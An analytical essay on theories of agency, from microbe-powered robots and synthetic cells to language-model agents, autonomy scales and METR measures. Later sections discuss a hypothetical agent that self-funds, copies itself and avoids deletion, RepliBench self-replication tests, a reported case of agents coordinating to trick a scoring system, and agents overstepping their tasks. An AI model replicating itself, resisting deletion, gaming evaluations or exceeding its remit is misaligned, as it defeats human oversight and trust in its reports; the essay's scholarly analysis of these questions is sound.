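EcoBot-II runs on living microbes that can starve, so it looks more like an animal than a robot vacuum does. If the microbes died, though, the robot would only stop, and an engineer could restart it with a new culture. Melhuish and colleagues describe the arrangement as a symbiosis between microbes and robot, and Froese and Ziemke agree. Only the microbes produce themselves. The robot's makers supplied its body and controller, along with the requirement to keep its energy stable.

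Froese and Ziemke suggest another way to view a more advanced version of the robot that finds its own food. Foraging would keep the microbes alive, and the microbes would power the foraging, so neither could continue without the other. The autonomous unit might then be this pattern of activity rather than the robot. A builder could strengthen the pattern by letting the microbes' condition affect the robot's controller.

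This idea may be too broad. In an ordinary robot vacuum, docking keeps the battery charged and the battery powers the trip to the dock, so by the same reasoning the vacuum would also contain an autonomous unit. Froese and Ziemke accept that a change of perspective might reveal such units in ordinary robots, but they admit that researchers lack both the tools and the theory to identify them.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots more vulnerable. The robots would have soft bodies with sensors throughout the material, so they could detect pressure, stretching and damage and act to keep their bodies in a safe condition. Man and Damasio expected this vulnerability to make robots behave more intelligently.

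Giving a robot a soft skin would improve on Di Paolo's firing ranges in one respect. The material determines when the skin tears, so designers don't have to specify that limit, and crossing it does real damage. But the robot still wouldn't be precarious, because it could sit in a drawer for years unharmed. To be more like a bacterium, it would have to keep renewing its own skin. Otherwise, its designers would supply both the body and the link between damage and avoidance, and the robot would only do the regulating.

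### Cells assembled from parts

Chemists have an advantage over roboticists here, because many of the molecules they work with break down and need replacing. A synthetic cell is a compartment, often a tiny fatty bubble, that researchers fill with selected molecules. Many synthetic cells contain machinery that makes proteins from genes. In *On the “Life-Likeness” of Synthetic Cells*, Damiano and Stano (2020) ask how to measure how close such a cell is to being alive.

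Lentini and colleagues tried a version of the Turing test for cells, in which synthetic cells exchanged chemical signals with the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*. They compared the bacteria's gene activity with its pattern when the bacteria signalled to one another. When the synthetic cells couldn't reply, 175 bacterial genes behaved differently from that pattern. When they could, 107 did. The researchers used this 39% reduction as an estimate of how lifelike the synthetic cells were.

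Damiano and Stano object that this score depends only on how the bacteria respond. The synthetic cells made just two proteins, one to detect the bacteria's signal and one to produce the reply. The researchers supplied about 100 other large molecules needed to make them. A simpler cell given a ready-made detector would also have scored 39%, and so would a far more complex one that made all of its own machinery.

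Damiano and Stano would instead compare a synthetic cell's organization with that of a minimal self-producing network. They tentatively suggest that the cells in the experiment would score less than 1%, but they leave open how to do the counting. A simple count of two molecules out of about 100 would give nearly 2%. Even that seems high, because both proteins were included for the signal exchange that the researchers wanted to study, and neither helps to maintain the cell. Counting only products that help to maintain the cell would give a score of zero.

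Researchers have since made systems that renew more of their own machinery. In 2025, Katsumi Hagino and colleagues reported a mixture that could regenerate 20 enzymes it needed to make proteins. These enzymes attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. The researchers diluted the mixture 2.5-fold in each of up to 20 rounds. After 20 rounds, dilution alone would have reduced the original enzymes to about one 90-millionth of their starting concentration, so the mixture must have been making working replacements.

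This is part of a self-producing organization, because the enzymes help make one another. But the researchers still supplied the genes, the raw materials and the ribosomes, which link the amino acids together. Ribosomes are a large omission, since a bacterial ribosome contains more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. A cell would also have to make its membrane and copy its genes. All of this is possible in principle, and each missing part gives chemists a more definite next task than most criteria for agency give a builder.

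Building agents from scratch may not be enough to understand agency. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno argues that researchers also need to study how living things came to produce agents, partly because this holds lessons for making artificial ones. He grants that building from scratch may seem the better way to produce very simple agents.

### The designer's difficulty

Suppose a designer wants a robot to have its own norm of staying warm. If she programs in a target temperature, the target seems to be hers. If she instead lets the robot's norms arise from whatever keeps it in existence, she can't be sure that staying warm will be one of them. She can only arrange conditions in which suitable norms might arise. Froese and Ziemke accept this consequence and want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent.

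One reply is that organisms don't choose their norms either, since natural selection shaped a bacterium's thresholds much as an engineer sets a robot's. This makes Froese and Ziemke's demand seem too strong, but the robot designed to stay warm still doesn't qualify as an agent, because it might last just as well in the cold. A designer may set the norm, as long as the system's continued existence depends on meeting it.

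Breeders deliberately selected dogs that like to herd, yet herding seems to be something the dog itself wants to do. This makes it difficult to argue that a designed agent cannot have norms of its own because designers, unlike natural selection, have aims. A critic can fairly answer that the breeders were modifying an animal that already had its own norms. This suggests that giving a system its first norms may be much harder than adjusting them later.

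In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise a more basic problem with the enactivist claim that an organism evaluates its own condition. If a change inside the organism does the evaluating, something would have to evaluate that change too, and so on without end. They also ask whether we could still speak of a mind if a blind mechanism can do the evaluating.

Defenders of adaptivity can accept a blind mechanism, such as a reaction that speeds up as a cell's energy falls. But an engineer could put an equivalent mechanism in a robot. Defenders who accept such a mechanism can't also claim that the robot lacks a special power of evaluation, so they have to rest the whole difference between organism and robot on self-production. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues explain that, for followers of Maturana, not even organisms have goals. On that view, a designer who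 copies the mechanisms hasn't left out any norms.

Others hope to find norms above the level of metabolism. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could have an autonomous identity, and returns to the robots with swapped sensors to explore what this would mean for robotics. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, locate norms in the way an agent's goals and patterns of sensing and moving depend on one another. An error is then a failure of coordination among them. Their example is infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place, see someone hide it in another, and still reach for the old place. The habit of reaching there conflicts with the goal of getting the toy.

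This would make the builder's task much easier. A robot with a metal body could have norms if its habits sustained one another, and the designer would supply the capacity to form habits without choosing which ones formed. However, the norms would belong to the habits, and the robot might acquire bad habits, such as circling a table leg because circling reinforced itself.

Whichever reply is right, a machine with its own norms might not do what its maker wants. Man and Damasio suggested that a robot with feelings would behave well towards others if it had to share their feelings. But the designers would have to build in this empathy, and unless the robot's own persistence depended on it, they would only be imposing another norm from outside.

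People get useful work from living things without giving them new norms. A brewer, for example, keeps yeast in a vat where what it does to stay alive also produces alcohol. An engineer could try the same with a cleaning robot that fed on household dust. It would have to clean to survive, so for a while its needs and its owner's would coincide. But it would starve in a spotless house, so it would do better in one that never stayed clean.

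## Judging language-model agents

The companies that sell language-model agents started with programs that continue a piece of text and added parts until the programs could carry out tasks. They were not trying to build something that maintains itself. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge these systems by the three conditions from 2009 (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) and conclude that they are not agents. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and its current version discusses systems from that year.

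### From continuing text to doing tasks

Their main example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, because later models largely keep its design. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The model splits the text so far into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, with similar lists for related tokens.
2. It passes the lists through 96 blocks of calculations, one after another. Each block relates the tokens to one another and transforms the lists.
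3. It calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one of the likeliest at random, weighted by probability.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

Given "Elephants don't play", the model will probably add "chess", because Rodney Brooks wrote a well-known paper with that title.

Billions of numbers called parameters determine these calculations. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so while GPT-3 is running, it carries nothing forward except the text. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

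Engineers use five kinds of addition to make such a model more like an agent:

- **Memory:** software stores or summarises earlier text, so the model can draw on more than its input can hold.
- **Planning:** the model writes out the steps of a task before starting on them.
- **Self-evaluation:** the model reviews its output and corrects it.
- **Tools:** the model's output can run code, search the web or operate other software.
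- **Several models together:** the models divide up the work or check one another's results.

Self-evaluation matters because errors accumulate when nobody is watching, whereas in a chat the user can catch a mistake before it affects anything else. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, a 50-step task has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no errors.

### The conditions it fails

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that some theories of mind would count language models as agents. One such theory holds that thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, and a language model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella. But they argue that not every output is an action. If the wind pushes someone towards a bicycle, for example, that person hasn't reached for it. They distinguish actions from other events by how the system is organized.

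They find that the model lacks individuality because people build, run and maintain it, and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. They also find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text contains.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks norms of its own because failure doesn't threaten it and its designers chose the measure of error that training reduces. The model can often find mistakes in its answer when asked, but otherwise continues without detecting them. They describe its output as "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable.

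Language models have some interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the computation, which then runs passively to the next token. But each token becomes part of the next input, so the model can change the conditions that shape its later output. The five additions strengthen this effect.

### Do the reasons still hold?

The argument from GPT-3's lack of memory is weaker now that language-model agents can keep records of their work. For example, an agent that works on a program for several hours can keep a file of everything it has tried and use it to decide what to do next. The model still has no lasting record of its work without that file. Because the model and its files do the work together, an assessor should usually judge the whole system.

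The argument about prompts has also weakened, because an agent can schedule its own next run or install software that gives it new ways to sense and act. Its own state then changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues meant by modulation. Someone still gave it the first instruction, but an action can be an agent's own even when someone else prompted it, as when a doctor treats a patient after being called to the hospital.

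Barandiaran and Almendros note that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, so a model may correct itself without a user asking. They also report that language models score far below people on tests of agent-like work, but this is no longer true in general. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

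None of this affects the arguments about individuality and norms, which don't depend on GPT-3. An agent's files persist without any activity by the agent. If it does nothing for a year, they will normally still be on the disk, and the model's parameters will be unchanged.

There may be an exception when the software regularly has an agent summarise its notes and then deletes the originals. A line such as "check every result twice, and copy this line into the next summary" will last only as long as the agent follows it, much as the habit of typing with two fingers fades if the typist stops. A single line can do little to prevent its own loss, but several lines might support one another by leading the agent to restore any that went missing. An assessor could test this by deleting a line and seeing whether the others lead the agent to write it again.

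Even this would be a very thin kind of self-maintenance, and it would belong to the set of lines rather than to the product a company sells. But it is compatible with Barandiaran and Almendros's view, since they don't rule out new forms of digital agency in the future.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an automaton rather than an agent, because it carries out operations without human help but doesn't set its own norms. Unlike earlier automata, it can converse and follow commands in ordinary language. They also call it a "library-that-talks", because a user can question a compressed version of its training text. They estimate that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about two million books.

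In one proposed vocabulary, "action" means what an agent does, "operation" means what a machine does, and "task" means something either can do. This lets us say that a human translator and a language model completed the same task without implying that the model acted.

On this account, a person who chats with the model supplies part of the conversation herself. Similarly, people can imagine talking to an absent friend and fill in the friend's side. A chatbot's replies do come from outside the user, but she still supplies the sense that someone is there.

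The model can also change how people act. A notebook stores what a writer has thought. A language model can suggest the next words before she has finished forming the sentence, and she may accept them as her own even though she would never have written them herself. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in her exchange with the machine. So a machine without agency of its own could still alter human agency more deeply than a notebook does.

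Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as both a library and an automaton. The library comparison suits a chatbot better than a system that rewrites a company's software overnight, because a library does nothing when nobody is using it. They do recognise that a model can give itself commands as well as answer questions. For long-running systems, "automaton" is the more useful term.

### A threshold based on history

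van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They take humans and higher animals as their models and define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". Three factors always influence what it does:

- its accessible history, or what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, or the ways it can interact with its environment, which it can extend
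- its external environment.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. The agent also develops new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may start trying to crack other objects.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the threshold to two systems from 2023. In the first, language models controlled characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character began with a short description of itself, then stored what happened to it, retrieved relevant memories and sometimes drew conclusions from them. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited others, some of whom changed their plans and invited more guests. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents inside the simulation.

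The other system, Coscientist, planned and ran real chemistry experiments. Its language model could search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment. But it started afresh after each experiment and couldn't add to its four tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that current language models were not yet agents, but that combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's access to the world might produce one.

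An agent that keeps records from one job to the next and writes its own tools has both features that Coscientist lacked. It is less clear whether such an agent forms new goals. If someone asks it to speed up a website and it decides to reorganise the database, the reorganisation is only a means to the goal it was given. If it then starts reorganising databases in other projects without being asked, it looks more like the monkey. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give no rule for separating new goals from new means, so assessors could disagree about many real cases.

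Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold almost reverses the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition, because it requires a history that belongs to the individual rather than activity that keeps the individual in existence. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms act authentically, since these organisms react to things such as light according to their type and not their individual experience. A program that keeps records might therefore pass, while a bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a clear example of an agent, fails.

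### Behaviour and architecture together

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) distinguishes whether a particular piece of behaviour was an action from whether the system can act at all, two questions that philosophers often conflate. Philosophers can take for granted that healthy adults can act, but they have to establish whether an AI system can before they can separate its actions from things that merely happen to it.

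Some researchers try to determine whether a language-model system is an agent by examining its architecture, and others by watching its behaviour. Wong thinks each approach fails on its own. Researchers who look only at architecture may reject a system just because it isn't built like the agents they already know. Those who look only at behaviour may see agency where there is none, since observers readily attribute it even to moving geometric shapes.

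In one set of conversation tests Wong describes, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Wong thinks researchers still doubted ChatGPT's agency partly because it did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Models have since improved greatly on those puzzles, so anyone who still doubts their agency has to rely more on arguments about architecture.

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. Wong suggests that this might give the model goals of its own "in some sense", and compares human feedback to the way people teach children. Barandiaran and Almendros instead treat the reward as a standard that comes from outside the model. The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because a child wants food and comfort before anyone starts to teach her. Like the breeders of herding dogs, her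 parents shape norms that already exist.

### What engineers measure

People who decide whether to deploy an agent mostly avoid this dispute. They measure what the system can do and how closely someone has to supervise it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
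| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent fails or needs permission for something risky |
| 5 | Observer | Only monitors |

As of June 2025, it listed OpenAI's Operator as an example of level 2 and the coding agent Devin as an example of level 4. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to classify the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives assessors a similar four-level scale, from systems that need a user's confirmation to systems that normally work without people. Such scales go back to a ten-level scheme for remote-controlled undersea work. The car industry's levels of driving automation show that regulators can use them too.

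An agent can move up a level on this scale without changing. If a user stops requiring approval for payments, the agent counts as more autonomous, although only the working arrangement has changed. The scale also has a practical weakness at level 4, because a user who receives too many approval requests may approve them without reading them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think one scale is not enough, so they rate systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the ratings into a profile. The profile would distinguish a program that can only play Go, but does so without help, from an assistant that handles many kinds of work under close supervision. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They don't require a system to have mental states like ours, so a robot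 can qualify without human-like beliefs about the room it crosses.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance (2026)*, which surveys 21 scholarly works, finds that some researchers still rely on Russell and Norvig's idea that a system is autonomous to the extent that it learns for itself. Lassiter and Bent include a narrower measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. The score is the total divided by the number of opportunities to use tools. For example, an agent with ten opportunities that chooses the best tool seven times, misuses a tool twice and ignores a better one once scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45.

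METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long skilled people take to do them. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is then four hours. This refers to human working time, and the model might finish the same task in ten minutes.

None of these measures requires self-production. An agent that repaired its own chips would get the same score as one that worked equally well but relied on a technician for repairs. Scoring them the same is reasonable for someone deciding how much work to hand over to an agent.

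Engineers' measures also do well on two of the demands for a usable criterion. They specify what to observe, and assessors who use the same tasks and rules should get similar results. But a high score shows only that an agent pursues a goal effectively, not whether the goal is its own.

### A program that pays for itself

The engineering and organizational questions both apply to a hypothetical language-model agent that rents servers, sells programming work online and pays the rent from its earnings. It copies itself to new servers and restarts any copy that fails. It has no owner, and the hosting company deletes it if it stops paying.

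Suppose a program has $900, pays $100 a day in server rent and earns $70 a day. It is losing $30 a day, so it will run out of money in 30 days. It detects this and gives up an unneeded server, which cuts the rent to $60 a day, so it now gains $10 a day. This looks like adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, because the program detected a dangerous tendency and reversed it before reaching the limit.

The following table compares it with several accounts of agency and self-maintenance.

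| Requirement | Would the program meet it? |
|---|---|
| Individuality, as the 2009 definition describes it | Probably, since its working, earning and paying depend on one another and would all stop without the others |
| Interactional asymmetry | Yes, if it decides which work to take and when to rent servers |
| Norms of its own | Arguably, since it will cease to exist if it fails to pay |
| Autopoiesis | No, since it doesn't produce the hardware it runs on |
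| Closure of constraints | No, since its payments maintain the servers only through many other processes |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold | Yes, if it keeps a history, extends its repertoire and forms new goals |

The 2009 definition allows an agent to depend on its environment, as a bacterium depends on sugar, so the fact that a hosting company keeps the program in existence doesn't by itself rule out agency. The company would also survive the loss of one customer, so it isn't part of the program's network in the way that the program's earnings are.

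The stronger objection is that the program pays people to build and maintain its machinery. For Jaeger, this would mean the program isn't an agent, but the 2009 definition doesn't require a system to make all its own parts.

A thousand copies of an agent on a thousand disks are no more precarious than one. Copying becomes relevant if the copies restart one another, in which case the group may be a better candidate for an individual than any single copy.

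In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute used its RepliBench evaluations to test many of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best models could set up copies on rented cloud computers and take model files from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, but were improving quickly. Those models are more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

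### What follows from "not an agent"

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that people rely on machines but don't trust them as they trust one another. If language models were agents like us, they argue, we could leave them to their own devices. If the models only have some agent-like qualities, we should keep fail-safes in place. But people also audit accountants and keep dangerous dogs on leads, and nobody doubts that accountants and dogs are agents. Whether a system needs fail-safes depends on what it might do.

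A system can behave in harmful, unsanctioned ways even if it doesn't produce and maintain itself, so a lack of agency in this sense doesn't make it safe. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of autonomy in current models may be a deliberate safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms could revolt. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found in August 2026 that OpenAI's test agents had coordinated for days to trick a scoring system.

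METR rates such incidents by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by deceptiveness, which concerns the steps it took to avoid detection. Assessors don't need a theory of life to apply these ratings. The word "knowingly" seems to imply a mind, but they could check instead whether the agent's instructions had ruled the behaviour out.

Whether a language model counts as an agent matters for deciding who is responsible for what it does. If a system's norms all come from other people, those people have some responsibility for what it does in following them. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that treating language models as agents misplaces human responsibility. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further and argue that agency is a status people grant in particular social settings, not a property of an individual. They think companies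 have an incentive to promote their models as agents, because the public may then blame the model instead of its developer.

That warning is worth taking seriously whether or not agency is a social status. But if agency is only a social status, it is hard to explain what the public would be getting wrong if it accepted a company's claim. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain the mistake more easily by pointing to what the model's organization lacks.

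Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that in law, an agent may act on behalf of someone else, as an attorney does for a client. A lawyer could therefore call a purchasing program its owner's agent and still agree with Jaeger that the program has no goals of its own. The program that pays for itself would be a harder case because it has no owner, although whoever released it might still be responsible, like someone who lets a dangerous animal loose.

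Whether a system is an agent may also affect its moral status. On the organizational account, an ordinary language-model agent has nothing at stake, so deleting it doesn't harm it, even if it produces text asking people not to. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it may be inappropriate to treat a system purely as an instrument if its actions are authentic, and a program with a long history of its own might meet that condition. But on most people's views, having a stake isn't enough for moral status, since bacteria have one and people see nothing wrong with killing them. Anyone who thinks moral status depends on the capacity to feel would need separate evidence that a system can feel.
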